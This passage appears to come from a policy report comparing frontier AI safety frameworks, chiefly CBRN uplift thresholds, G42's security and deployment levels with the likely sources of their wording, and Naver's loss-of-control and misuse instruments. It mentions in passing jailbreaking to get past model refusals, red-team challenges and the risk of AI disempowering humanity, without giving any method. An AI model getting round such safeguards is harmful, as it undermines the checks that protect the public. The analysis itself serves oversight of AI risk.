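Several companies have a further threshold for helping experts create something new. OpenAI explained in 2023 that even a weak new threat would be an early sign of catastrophic ones, against which vaccines and other defences might be poor or nonexistent. It set the high level at helping an expert create a "novel threat vector" and the critical level at helping one create a "highly dangerous" one. Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had a separate level for helping someone with a PhD or more develop new biological threats. Magic covered both a non-expert who synthesises a pandemic agent and an expert who synthesises a novel threat in a single sentence. G42 also included the design of new weapons with "substantially greater potential for damage", but did not say who would design them.

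Companies agree less about thresholds for help to experts than about those for novices. The Forum found full consensus only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled actors. Amazon has no threshold for experts. Google DeepMind had removed its separate level for experts by version 2.0, and the Tracked Capability Level for CBRN in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) again concerns actors with low to medium resources. OpenAI dropped its weaker clause on experts in April 2025 but kept the one for highly dangerous new agents.

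In March 2025, Anthropic added a second threshold, for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. It later replaced this with a threshold for new weapons, which it revised in May 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the attackers as a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses the threshold if it can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit, and if the resulting weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. No other company's threshold for experts is as specific about the people, the money and the scale of harm.

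### Meta and xAI

Meta starts from what attackers might achieve. According to METR, its framework lists three outcomes in biology and chemistry and describes threat scenarios under each. The first outcome is the spread of known medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skills, and one of its scenarios involves small cells that can "consistently execute" complex laboratory protocols. The second is skilled groups making high-impact weapons, and the third is groups with extensive resources developing new agents. Meta then asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. Meta uses its own format, but the outcomes still range from novices with known weapons to experts developing new ones.

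Like Amazon's "reliably", Meta's "consistently" sets a practical test, since someone who can recite a protocol may still fail in the laboratory. The Forum also cautioned that information may not be enough without materials and laboratory access. It recommended using the core threshold mainly to decide whether further assessment or safeguards are needed.

xAI has a number where others have an adjective. It built an internal set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and will release a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. This is much easier to check than "significant", at least for someone with access to the questions. But it measures how often the model refuses, and a model could pass while having all the knowledge a novice would need. METR counts xAI among the nine companies with capability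 thresholds, which is generous in this case.

The frameworks from Naver, NVIDIA and Cohere, the three companies without capability thresholds, have no equivalent sentence. Naver mentions biochemical weapons as an example of misuse and NVIDIA lists CBRN among potential risks, while Cohere focuses on other harms, such as malware.

### Copying, shared advice or agreement

Microsoft's levels are the clearest case of copying. They closely follow the grid in OpenAI's beta framework, which came out more than a year earlier.

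| Level | OpenAI, December 2023 | Microsoft, by March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Information about as useful as textbooks and search engines | No response, or information that is already public |
| Medium | Existing experts can create a known threat | An existing expert gets some help with a known threat |
| High | An expert can develop a novel threat, or someone with basic training can create a threat | An expert gets meaningful help with a novel threat, or a medium-skilled actor with a known one |
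| Critical | An expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat, anyone can create a known one, or the model can complete the whole process without human intervention | An expert gets meaningful help with a highly dangerous novel threat, or a low-skilled actor faces much lower barriers to a known one |

Expert advice could explain why Microsoft worried about the same people and weapons as OpenAI. But it is unlikely to explain why Microsoft put all five combinations at the same levels and used the same phrase, "highly dangerous novel threat", for the worst of them. Microsoft did make changes, leaving out the clause about full automation and adding delivery of the weapon. OpenAI abandoned most of this arrangement in April 2025, but METR was still quoting it from Microsoft's framework that December.

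G42's "introductory biology experience" also resembles OpenAI's example of an introductory undergraduate biology course, and no other framework in the first table uses the word "introductory". A single phrase is weaker evidence than a whole grid, and G42 could have taken it from another text that had borrowed from OpenAI.

Shared advice explains much of the rest. Anthropic consulted biosecurity specialists on its first threat models, and the Forum held discussions with people from universities, industry and government. The Forum also cites a June 2023 paper by Sandbrink that describes the danger similarly, so the concern was circulating before any company had published a framework.

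Deliberate agreement among the Forum's members explains less of the similarity. Magic and G42 were not members, yet they wrote much the same threshold. The Forum published its consensus after all six members had published their own thresholds, and its summary looks like a generalised version of Anthropic's wording. Anthropic's policy referred to significantly assisting "individuals or groups" in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" weapons, and the Forum used the same verbs in the same order. If the members had agreed on a standard sentence, they might have been expected to keep to it, but four months after the Forum published its consensus, Google DeepMind moved further away with its reference scenarios and expected harm.

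The members did influence one another. OpenAI thanked "industry peers" for their contributions to version 2. The novice in that version has a "basic relevant technical background", which is close to the "basic technical backgrounds" Anthropic had written six months before. Anthropic's example of an undergraduate degree had followed OpenAI's undergraduate course. The borrowing probably ran in both directions, so a later company that mentions undergraduates could have taken the idea from either. Google DeepMind cites Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and the Forum in version 3.1, although its own threshold now has the least wording in common with theirs.

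## G42: four security levels and four deployment levels

G42 is a technology holding group in Abu Dhabi that works in fields from molecular biology to space exploration and helps build AI models for Arabic speakers. It signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and announced its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025, days before the Paris summit (G42, 2025). The framework has one scale for deployment and one for security, each with four numbered levels. Google DeepMind had introduced this unusual design less than nine months earlier.

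### Two capabilities and eight levels

G42 sets "Frontier Capability Thresholds", the points at which a model needs much stronger safeguards. In the passages that METR reprints, an "initial list" covers two dangers, which are help with biological weapons and the automation of powerful cyberattacks "against unsecured or secured targets" in a way that could cause critical damage. Every target is one or the other, so the threshold depends entirely on what counts as critical damage. Two months later, OpenAI was more specific and referred to automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets".

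G42's online summary of the framework lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as possible later additions. G42 was less careful in its press release, which described the thresholds as already covering "autonomous decision-making risks".

G42 calls its two scales Deployment Mitigation Levels and Security Mitigation Levels. The table paraphrases the goal of each level.

| Level | Deployment | Security |
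|---|---|---|
| 1 | No new safeguards against catastrophic misuse | No new measures against catastrophic theft; G42 may release the model openly |
| 2 | Even a determined user cannot reliably get advice on CBRN weapons or automate powerful cyberattacks | Malicious individuals and organisations, including state-sponsored ones, are highly unlikely to get the weights |
| 3 | Safeguards resist sophisticated attempts at misuse | Security resists concerted attempts, with state support, to steal weights or key algorithmic secrets |
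| 4 | Safeguards resist concerted attempts at misuse, with state support | Security resists concerted attempts, with state support, to steal weights |

G42's framework requires the company to restrict a model's deployment if it cannot reach the deployment level the model needs, and to pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot reach the security level. Anthropic had made the same distinction in 2023, because an unreleased model can still be stolen. G42's wording is firmer than the first version of Google DeepMind's framework, which let the company add more precise tests instead of pausing. But "restricted" could mean anything from withholding a model to limiting who may buy it, and G42's press release mentions limits on deployment but not a pause in development.

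### What the numbers mean on other scales

Level 3 at G42 means something quite different from level 3 on RAND's scale or Anthropic's. The next table shows which attackers each security level should withstand. Google DeepMind's column gives the company's own rough RAND equivalents, and Anthropic's follows version 2.2 of its policy.

| Level | G42 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Anthropic, May 2025 | RAND |
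|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Malicious individuals and organisations, including state-sponsored ones | RAND's levels 3 to 4 | Opportunistic attackers | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Concerted attempts with state support | RAND's level 4 | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and states using untargeted methods | Criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
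| 4 | Concerted attempts with state support | RAND's level 5 | States | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations |

G42's level 2, the second-lowest of its four security levels, is the strictest if taken literally. Its wording does not distinguish between stronger and weaker states, so it could require the company to stop even the most capable ones, which RAND thought impossible in 2024.

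The two highest security levels are almost identical. Both require security that withstands concerted attempts with state support. Level 3 also protects "key algorithmic secrets", which level 4 doesn't mention, so the level with "maximum safeguards" covers less, as written, than the one below it. This is probably a drafting error, but it means staff can't tell from the stated goals what they would have to improve to move a model from level 3 to level 4.

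The measures in G42's online summary are likely to fall short of its goals, so they give outsiders a better idea of how well G42 would protect a model. Level 2 has access controls and simulated attacks. Level 3 adds encryption, access that needs several people's approval, and a "zero-trust" network, in which every user and device must prove its identity even inside the company. RAND lists approval by several people at SL3, whereas G42 lists it at a level meant for attackers with state support. For level 4, the summary lists only "maximum security measures".

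The deployment scale increases more evenly and closely follows Google DeepMind's first version, except that G42's numbering starts at 1 instead of 0. Both scales begin with ordinary safeguards, then target specific dangerous abilities, then add testing by a team of attackers. At the highest level, G42 wants safeguards that withstand even attackers with state support, while Google DeepMind wanted high confidence that nobody could access the ability.

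G42 made level 2 much broader. Besides weapons advice and cyberattacks, it covers misinformation campaigns, fraud material and illicit text, images and video. Anthropic had deliberately kept misinformation out of its framework. If G42 applied the sentence as written, a reliable trick for producing scam emails would count as a failure at level 2, just as a trick for getting weapons advice would. Level 3 is also demanding, because its safeguards should resist sophisticated attacks. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*, an Australian summary of findings from the International AI Safety Report, safeguards against misuse had improved in 2025 but were still fragile against such attacks.

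Even within G42's framework, the same level number means different degrees of protection for security and deployment, so "level 2" is ambiguous unless the scale is named. At level 2, security must withstand state-sponsored thieves, but deployment safeguards need to withstand only "a determined actor". The deployment scale doesn't mention state support until level 4. Treating theft more strictly is arguably justified, because a thief can remove every safeguard from a stolen model.

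### Where the wording came from

The two scales suggest that G42 modeled its structure on version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. Google DeepMind replaced its own security levels with RAND's in February 2025, the month G42 published, so G42 probably had the older version when it was drafting. The file name of G42's document, which appears in a link in the March 2025 edition of METR's comparison, also contains Google DeepMind's title, "Frontier Safety Framework", though this is weak evidence by itself because the words are generic.

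The wording within the levels is closer to two papers by Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. One of them, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, September 2024), gives an example of an if-then rule for a model that could guide someone through making a weapon of mass destruction. A developer could deploy such a model only where "a determined actor would reliably fail to elicit such advice", and store it only where it was "highly unlikely that a terrorist individual or organization could obtain the model weights". Under G42's deployment level 2, "a determined actor" also cannot "reliably elicit" weapons advice. Under its security level 2, it is "highly unlikely that a malicious individual or organization" could obtain the weights.

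G42's framework matches the second paper, Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (December 2024), even more closely. The paper proposed stronger safeguards for models that could help moderately resourced states develop weapons of mass destruction. The safeguards should "resist even concerted attempts, with support from state programs", to jailbreak the model (talk it out of its refusals) or steal its weights. The same nine words appear in G42's security level 3, followed by the part about theft, and in its deployment level 4, followed by the part about jailbreaks. Two companies working on the same problem would be unlikely to arrive at that phrase independently.

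This origin would explain several oddities in G42's text. Where Karnofsky limited his storage rule to terrorists, G42 wrote "malicious" and added a list of examples beginning with "state sponsored", which turned a demanding but achievable standard into an extreme one. G42 also describes security level 3 as suitable for models that could "uplift state programs". Karnofsky's second paper mentions state programmes, but neither of G42's two thresholds does. Finally, G42's four levels start with ordinary practice, so they need three grades of special safeguards, and Karnofsky had described only two. G42 added a new deployment level between his two, but for security it seems to have used his stronger grade twice.

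How G42 came to use the wording is less certain, but the likely intermediaries are METR and SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. In its press release, G42 thanked both for insights that helped shape the framework's governance and its strategies for reducing risk. Karnofsky had worked with METR in 2023 to define policies of this kind and argue for them in public, and in both papers he credited discussions with people from METR. METR's staff may have passed on his wording, G42 may have read the papers itself, or he and G42 may both have drawn on something METR had drafted.

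G42 took much of its text from Karnofsky's example, which summarised and extended the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Karnofsky wrote that the example overlapped substantially with those policies but did not simply copy any one of them. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. The structure of G42's framework very likely began at Google DeepMind.

METR and SaferAI both helped G42 and also assess published frameworks, which creates a conflict of interest. SaferAI grades frameworks, so it is judging a document it helped to shape. The problem is milder for METR, which compares frameworks element by element, largely through quotations that readers can judge for themselves. METR counts G42 among the companies that have capability thresholds, conditions for halting development and most of the other elements it lists as common. Both organisations' assessments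 may still be right, but a favourable assessment of G42 from either is weaker evidence than one of a company it had not advised.

### What G42 left out and what it added

G42's largest omission is automated AI research. Of the nine frameworks in which METR found capability thresholds, six, including all three pioneers', have one for models that automate or greatly speed up AI research. Meta considers this ability when it tests for other dangers. G42 has no such threshold, although its wording seems to come from Karnofsky's December paper, which includes one. Karnofsky argued that a model able to replace the researchers at a leading company could do the work of hundreds of thousands of additional people, and that other dangers might then develop faster than anyone could prepare for them.

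G42's framework does not monitor whether a model can speed up or automate AI research. G42 could reasonably say that it was nowhere near building such a model in early 2025, but it could easily have written a rule for that ability in advance. The omission also affects the security scale, because level 3 is meant to protect "key algorithmic secrets", and this ability would make those secrets most valuable to a thief. In Google DeepMind's later frameworks, only models with this ability call for RAND's SL3 and SL4.

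G42 also added points of its own, including one about biological design tools, which are specialised models that help scientists design molecules or organisms. It said that developing ways to measure and reduce their risks was critical, but noted that there was less research to build on than for chatbots. Karnofsky mentioned these tools too, but they matter more to a group like G42 that works in molecular biology than to a company that sells only a chatbot.

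G42's press release also named four members of its Frontier AI Governance Board. Andrew Jackson, the Chief Responsible AI Officer, led the board, and the others were the head of technology risk, the head of responsible AI and the general counsel. Naming officers makes it harder for a company to let a task lapse unnoticed. But Jackson was also chief executive of Inception, the G42 company that housed its safety evaluation suite, so he was responsible both for a business that tested models and for the board that checked whether they complied.

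The timetable has three phases. In the first six months, G42 would set up its governance, basic security and definitions of capabilities. By the end of the first year, it would extend the safeguards to its operations, with simulated attacks and monitoring. After that, it would keep improving them and work more with outsiders. Cabral reported the same deadlines, which fell in August 2025 and February 2026, in *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern over regulation risks*. G42 also promised a public transparency report and an external review every year. Karnofsky had found plans for external audits in earlier company policies, but a yearly schedule lets outsiders see when one is late.

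### What G42 has done since

G42 published its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (October 2025) on time. The report covers all of the group's work on responsible AI, with the safety framework as one of 23 initiatives in a two-year plan. It does not state whether G42 had completed the first phase of the framework's timetable, but it contains enough detail to answer this in part.

By October the governance structures existed, at least on paper. A Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee had taken over the board's duties and also reviewed other risky uses of AI. Before a project starts, its team must submit a risk assessment, which goes to this committee if the project involves frontier models. If the committee finds the risk too high and the team cannot reduce it, the project does not proceed. An Executive Council sits above the committee. It had written terms of reference and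 was "ready to actively engage", which suggests that it had done little so far, two months after the first phase should have ended.

The second-phase tasks were still under way, which was reasonable with four months to go. G42 required both automated and manual red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It was introducing continuous monitoring and had set up a repository to track every model from the design stage, including its tests, risk assessments and uses. It was still adding information on responsible AI to its model cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and limits. Ninety-two percent of full-time employees had completed basic training, which covered AI risks and the European Union's AI Act.

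G42 wrote that it "will conduct" annual external audits. The framework was only eight months old, so G42 had not yet missed a deadline. A more serious gap is that G42's report mentions the deployment and security levels without assigning one to any model. The levels can only affect what G42 does if somebody decides that a particular model needs level 2 and then checks whether the model's safeguards meet that level. Perhaps all of G42's models belonged at level 1, which requires no special safeguards. If so, G42 could have said so and given the test results.

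The same report does not mention the X-Risks Leaderboard, which G42 had launched together with the framework. The leaderboard was meant to put the framework into practice by publicly comparing models' risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. The report's section on G42's role in independent evaluation describes two other leaderboards instead. One tests medical models for clinical reasoning and safety, and the other scores Arabic text on six qualities, such as correctness, conciseness and harmlessness. Neither measures whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid.

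There is little evidence from 2026. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), published in July, names Sreejith Balakrishnan of G42 among its participants, so the company was still taking part in international discussions of AI safety. That doesn't show whether G42 met the February 2026 deadline or commissioned an audit. Other companies are also hard to check. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reports that implementation of the 12 published frameworks can be mixed and is difficult for outsiders to verify.

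Based on this record, G42 has changed how it reviews and documents its models and has reported publicly on those changes. There is no comparable evidence that its four security levels and four deployment levels have affected how it secures or releases a model.

### Chips, Microsoft and Washington

G42 may have had a commercial reason to emphasise security in its framework. The United States government controls exports of the most advanced AI chips, and a company in Abu Dhabi that wants to build large models needs those chips and must convince American officials that it will keep the models secure. If so, G42 wrote the framework less for the public than for those officials and for Microsoft, one of G42's main partners.

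Some evidence fits this explanation. The press release for the framework lists Microsoft, NVIDIA, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm as partners. All are American, and all except Microsoft are mainly chip companies. G42 later founded the Responsible AI Future Foundation, a research institute, with Microsoft and an Abu Dhabi university. It also announced Stargate UAE, an AI infrastructure project, with OpenAI, Oracle, NVIDIA, SoftBank and Cisco. The framework's emphasis on state-sponsored thieves from security level 2 upwards would also appeal to American officials who worry about other governments getting hold of advanced AI.

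But the same facts have other explanations. G42 had promised at Seoul to publish a framework by the Paris summit, and most of the other companies with frameworks published around the same time, including American ones that had no need to reassure the US government about exports. The phrase about state support seems to come from Karnofsky, who was writing about weapons and stolen models, not the chip trade. The security levels protect model weights and data, whereas export officials also want to know where the chips are and who is using them. G42 also allows open release at level 1, which it would have had little reason to advertise if its main aim was to show that nothing would leak.

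G42's stated audience also extends beyond the US government. In its October 2025 report, G42 aligns its work with an American risk management standard, principles from the OECD and the G7, the European Union's AI Act and the UAE's own guidelines. Neither that report nor the press release connects the framework to chips or export licences. The Seoul deadline is enough to explain why G42 published when it did. Access to chips may help to explain why it signed at Seoul, but the evidence is circumstantial.

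G42 may still follow the framework even if it wanted to reassure its suppliers. A company that could lose its chips has a stronger reason to keep its security promises than one that risks only bad publicity, as long as the supplier or the American government checks. To do so, they would need more information than G42 has published, starting with the level it has assigned to each of its models.

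## Naver: borrowed testing intervals and a framework of its own

Naver is a South Korean internet company that runs a search engine, a shopping platform and a cloud business, and trains its own language models under the name HyperCLOVA X. It signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Naver (2024) published its AI Safety Framework on 17 June, less than four weeks after the summit and almost eight months before G42's. A newspaper report, *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI*, called it the first attempt of its kind in South Korea. METR's August 2024 list of published policies did not yet include Naver's.

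The framework is only a few pages long and covers two risks. For loss of control, Naver uses a "risk assessment scale", which mainly sets how often to test. For misuse, it uses a "risk assessment matrix", which sorts AI systems by their purpose and by how much they need safeguards. The scale's timetable looks very much like Google DeepMind's. The matrix has no close counterpart in the first three policies.

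Naver published the framework in Korean and English, and the two editions differ on important points. The current copies list Naver's AI Safety Center as their manager. Naver founded that centre only in March 2026, so at least the covers are newer than the date printed on them. The scale and the matrix, however, match a web version that Naver (2024) posted on 7 August 2024.

### Loss of control

Naver defines loss of control as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". This phrase almost certainly comes from large surveys of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023, which asked how likely future AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind used the phrase in the first version of its framework.

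The Korean edition of Naver (2024) supports this. It describes the danger in Korean as a future in which people can no longer influence AI systems, then adds the six English words in brackets. The words were therefore not introduced in translation, and Naver's staff must have had an English text in mind when they wrote the original. They left out extinction and the word "permanent".

The survey question was meant to elicit a probability from experts, and it works less well as a definition in a safety framework because it describes only the final outcome and gives testers nothing to look for in current models. Anthropic's first policy gave testers a list of self-copying tasks for this purpose.

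The scale divides AI into three types by technological level. "Hyperscale" AI has no testing cycle. "Frontier" AI, the most capable systems that exist now or will exist soon, gets a test every three months, or earlier if its performance has grown sixfold. For "future" AI, Naver will choose a cycle once it knows what such systems can do. It isn't entirely clear which type Naver's own model is. In a post of 19 August 2024, Naver (2024) called HyperCLOVA X both a frontier model and the world's third hyperscale generative model in the same sentence. Presumably the stricter rule applies, which would mean a test every three months.

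Naver's scale grades the technology and not the risk. Naver names no test for loss of control, no result that would count as alarming, and no step it would take after such a result. Other companies are not far ahead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave no company more than 34 percent. It found measures against loss of control badly underdeveloped across the industry, with most companies describing open research directions instead.

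### Three months and sixfold

The Seoul text contains no testing interval, so Naver had to take its numbers from elsewhere or set its own. The table compares Naver's numbers with the two sets available at the time. OpenAI's framework, with its twofold trigger, is the less similar of the two.

| Framework | Growth that triggers a test | What has to grow | Time that triggers a test | Warning margin |
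|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Fourfold | Effective compute | Three months | Sixfold |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Sixfold | Effective compute | Three months of fine-tuning | Sixfold, or three months of fine-tuning |
| Naver, June 2024 | Sixfold | "Performance", which training compute can indicate | Three months | None |

Naver's two numbers match Google DeepMind's, which were published exactly one month earlier. Naver is much more likely to have taken them from Google DeepMind, which used them for the same purpose, than from Anthropic. Anthropic's policy also contains a three and a six, but its six is only the margin, so Naver would have had to combine it with the three-month interval by mistake. Google DeepMind and Naver also both stated the interval as an intention, with Google DeepMind "aiming" to test this often and Naver calling it a "goal".

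The sixfold increase refers to effective compute, which Anthropic and Google DeepMind defined differently. Anthropic defined it as roughly the computing power needed to train a model without any improvements in technique, and tracked it through measures of ability, such as how well the model predicts unseen text. Google DeepMind defined it as a single figure combining model size, the amount of data, better algorithms and computing power, using scaling laws, the regular relationships between these inputs and a model's performance. Google DeepMind estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large.

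Naver wrote "performance" in English and "capability" in Korean. Neither has a natural unit. If a model answers 30 percent of the questions on a test correctly, no successor can score six times as high. Google DeepMind's footnote may explain the wording, since it calls effective compute "a measure of the performance of a foundation model". If Naver's staff paraphrased that footnote, they kept the word "performance" but left out the definition that made a sixfold increase meaningful.

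Naver's framework still includes a measurable quantity, but it is optional and cruder than effective compute. Naver notes that capability usually grows with a model's size, so the approximate computing power used in training can serve as an indicator, but this doesn't count gains from better methods. Suppose Naver trains a model with three times the computing power of the last one, using methods that make each unit of computing power twice as effective. Effective compute has grown sixfold, so a test is due under Google DeepMind's rule, but training compute has grown only threefold, so under Naver's rule the model can wait for the next quarterly test.

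On the day Google DeepMind published its framework, *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* (Albergotti, 2024) also simplified the rule, describing the trigger as a sixfold increase in the computing power used for training and omitting the correction for better methods. Naver's staff may have read a similar version or simplified the rule themselves.

The cruder measure does little harm as long as Naver tests every quarter, because that limits any delay to three months. The missing margin is more serious. Google DeepMind tied its interval to early warning tests, but Naver could not set a margin because it had named no dangerous capability for such tests to warn of.

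Naver also applied the timetable to a different danger. Google DeepMind used it to look for its Critical Capability Levels, and left the risk of AI systems acting against humans to future versions of its framework. Naver used it only for loss of control, and its misuse matrix has no testing interval.

The fit is also awkward for a reason that appears only in the Korean edition. Naver writes there that loss of control is not a risk that rises steadily as performance improves, though some people think it could arise once AI becomes advanced enough. A risk that appears suddenly calls for frequent checks, but growth in performance is a poor guide to when the next check is due. Naver would need some other sign that the danger is near.

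Naver copied its three-month testing interval from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but by December 2025 neither of them still had one. In its comparison of companies, METR still quoted a quarterly test only for Naver.

### The misuse matrix

Naver's second instrument places an AI system in one of four cells, based on whether the system is for general or special purposes and whether its need for safeguards is low or high.

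| | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Release it and monitor it afterwards | Withhold it until further safeguards have reduced the risk |
| Special purpose | Release it only to authorised users | Do not release it |

Naver adds that a general-purpose system must not give users abilities reserved for special uses. A public chatbot should therefore refuse questions that a specialist tool might answer for a qualified person.

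The two editions differ most in their example of a special use. The English example is "biochemical weaponization", and since the matrix allows special systems for authorised users, a literal reader would conclude that Naver is prepared to give some people an AI system for making weapons. The Korean example is the development of biochemical substances, an ordinary field of research with dangerous applications, and the Korean edition does not mention weapons. Naver's English press release also uses "biochemical material development", so the wording in the English framework is probably a translation error. METR repeats that wording, listing biochemical weaponisation as the example of misuse that Naver covers.

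Anthropic's first policy had already allowed "tiered access" in limited cases, under which vetted researchers might use risky biology capabilities for cancer research. The similarity to Naver's framework is weak evidence of borrowing, because any company that thinks about dual-use science could arrive at the idea of restricting a dangerous ability to qualified people, and Naver's wording doesn't resemble Anthropic's. The rules also differ. Anthropic would give access to a dangerous model if it could do so safely and with enough oversight. If a special-purpose system had a high need for safeguards, Naver would not release it to anyone, although it described such cases as theoretical.

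That makes the matrix firmer than it looks. METR counts Naver among the nine companies with conditions for halting a release, and two of the matrix's four cells support that classification. The weak point is that Naver sets no level at which the need for safeguards changes from "low" to "high". It wants several departments to work out together how likely a risk is, but two teams could still put the same system in different cells without either breaking a rule.

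Naver does specify who makes decisions about risks. In 2024, its Future AI Center discussed risks at the working level, a risk management group chose which ones to take to the board, and the board's risk management committee made the final decision.

### What Naver left out

Naver's framework lacks capability thresholds. By METR's reading, it also has no conditions for halting development and no plan for drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. Naver is the only one of the 12 companies without a passage on the security of model weights. The Seoul commitments, which Naver signed, ask for one, so its framework falls short of them as well as of the first three policies. This gap undermines the matrix, because Naver can restrict a system to authorised users only as long as nobody else has the weights.

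The Korean edition helps to explain why Naver's framework has no capability thresholds. It defines misuse as a risk that exists regardless of how technically advanced an AI system is. On that view, the risk depends on the field in which people use a model and the safeguards around it, so there is no point in waiting for the model to reach a certain ability. Capability thresholds assume instead that the danger depends on what the model can do.

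Naver's view suits fraud and disinformation, where even fairly simple models can do harm, but it suits biological weapons badly. A weak model that gives wrong answers about pathogens adds little danger however careless its owner is, while a very capable one may need safeguards that no company has yet built. Without a threshold, Naver has no rule for judging when it has moved from the first situation to the second.

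### Safety for a particular society

Naver says it created its own framework because safety depends partly on where people use a model. It wants to train and evaluate models with local data and "within the proper cultural and societal context", which it calls a sociotechnical approach. In Naver's press release, chief executive Choi Soo-yeon argued that the company's experience with HyperCLOVA X had proved that culture, geopolitics and local understanding affect a model's safety as well as its performance.

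Naver worked with universities and other partners to build Korean datasets called SQuARe, KoSBi and KoBBQ. It used them for HyperCLOVA X and made parts of the research public. Some of the work adapted tests written for English-speaking cultures. A test built around American prejudices can miss Korean ones, so a model could do well on it and still insult Koreans.

The argument is weaker for the severe risks covered by the Seoul commitments, since a pathogen is equally dangerous in every country. Language can still matter for these risks, because a model may refuse a request in English and answer it in Korean. G42 wrote that it may test models for dangerous abilities in the languages they produce, such as Arabic or Hindi. Naver could have made the same point about Korean, but its examples concern bias and social sensitivities.

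Naver also had a commercial reason to argue that safety is partly local. It offers "sovereign AI", meaning models that a country develops around its own language and needs, and it announced the framework as part of taking that business abroad. It planned to work with foreign governments and companies to identify the risks particular to each culture. Treating safety as partly local makes a local supplier more attractive than an American one. This commercial motive helps explain why Naver gave the argument so much space in such a short document, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

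### Version 2.0

Naver (2026) published version 2.0 on 7 July 2026. It now calls the 2024 framework "Beta", a label that does not appear on the earlier document. Version 2.0 drops the three-month interval, the sixfold trigger and the loss-of-control scale. Naver says it built the new list of risks on the misuse risks from 2024, but does not explain what happened to the loss-of-control risks.

The new framework covers services rather than models. Naver sorts risks into nine combinations of whom they affect (users, members of society or the "AI service ecosystem") and what is at stake (life and physical safety, economic value or freedom from unjust discrimination). Biological weapons would presumably come under life and physical safety, but Naver doesn't mention them.

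Naver's revised matrix still divides uses into special and general, but its other axis is now how much impact a service may have on the people and values Naver wants to protect.

| Case | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Special use, high need or impact | Do not release | Assess the impact before launch and keep testing afterwards |
| Special use, low need or impact | Authorised users only | Set up suitable safeguards in advance |
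| General use, high need or impact | Withhold until safeguards have reduced the risk | Set up suitable safeguards in advance |
| General use, low need or impact | Release and monitor | Set up safeguards, then respond and improve after launch |

The top row shows the biggest change. Under the 2024 rule, the most dangerous systems stayed unreleased, whereas the 2026 rule assumes they will launch and requires an assessment first. Naver says it uses safety tests to determine whether a service meets its standards, so it may still hold back one that fails, but it no longer promises to. The text also no longer contains the conditions for halting a release that METR credited to Naver in December 2025.

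The special domain also has a new source, and now consists of the areas that count as "high-impact AI" under South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. In 2024 Naver promised to work closely with the Frontier Model Forum. In 2026 it instead names South Korea's AI Safety Institute, a Korean technology association and the UN Global Compact. The AI Basic Act has the clearest influence of any outside text on version 2.0, and little remains of Google DeepMind's framework.

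Naver gives sensible reasons for turning to services. In 2024 a typical product sent every request to one large language model, but many products now combine several models, some of them from other companies. A model that is harmless in a shopping guide can also be risky elsewhere. The old trigger would be hard to apply to products that combine models, because Naver may not know how much computing power another company used to train its model.

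None of this is a reason to stop testing the models that Naver trains itself. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) and *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) show that it was still developing them. Naver could argue that these models fall outside the Seoul commitments because they trail the world's best, but it does not make that argument in version 2.0, and in 2024 it called HyperCLOVA X a frontier model. The commitments require a public explanation for a change of approach. Naver has given one for adding services but not for removing loss of control. The removal is also oddly timed, because Naver is introducing AI agents that act on a user's behalf and acknowledges that they may bring risks it will have to define later.

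### Tests on HyperCLOVA X

Naver was testing its models before it had a framework. The *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (April 2024) describes tests of the model's harmlessness in Korean and English, alongside tests of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics. *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs* reports that it was the safest of the models in a comparison by Naver itself. That comparison measured how a model responds, whereas the tests in the first three policies measure what a model could do for someone who gets past its refusals.

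Also in April 2024, Naver took part in a public red-teaming challenge. Naver (2024) reported that more than a thousand people held about 20,000 conversations with four Korean companies' models, trying to provoke harmful answers. The challenge covered seven subjects, including discrimination, disinformation, illegal content, jailbreaking and cyberattacks. Of these seven, only cyberattacks have their own thresholds in the first versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks.

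In August 2024, after publishing the framework, Naver described regular red-team tests of HyperCLOVA X in 14 areas, including hate speech, violence, bias, factual errors and copyright infringement. These tests are useful, but they would look much the same if Naver had never written its loss-of-control scale.

A quarterly schedule would have produced about eight rounds of loss-of-control tests between June 2024 and July 2026, but no results seem to be public. Naver may have run the tests without publishing the results, since the framework did not require publication. It may also have had nothing to run, because the scale specified no tests. Version 2.0 mentions a regular AI Safety Progress Report, which could show whether Naver ran any tests, but no copy seems to be public either.

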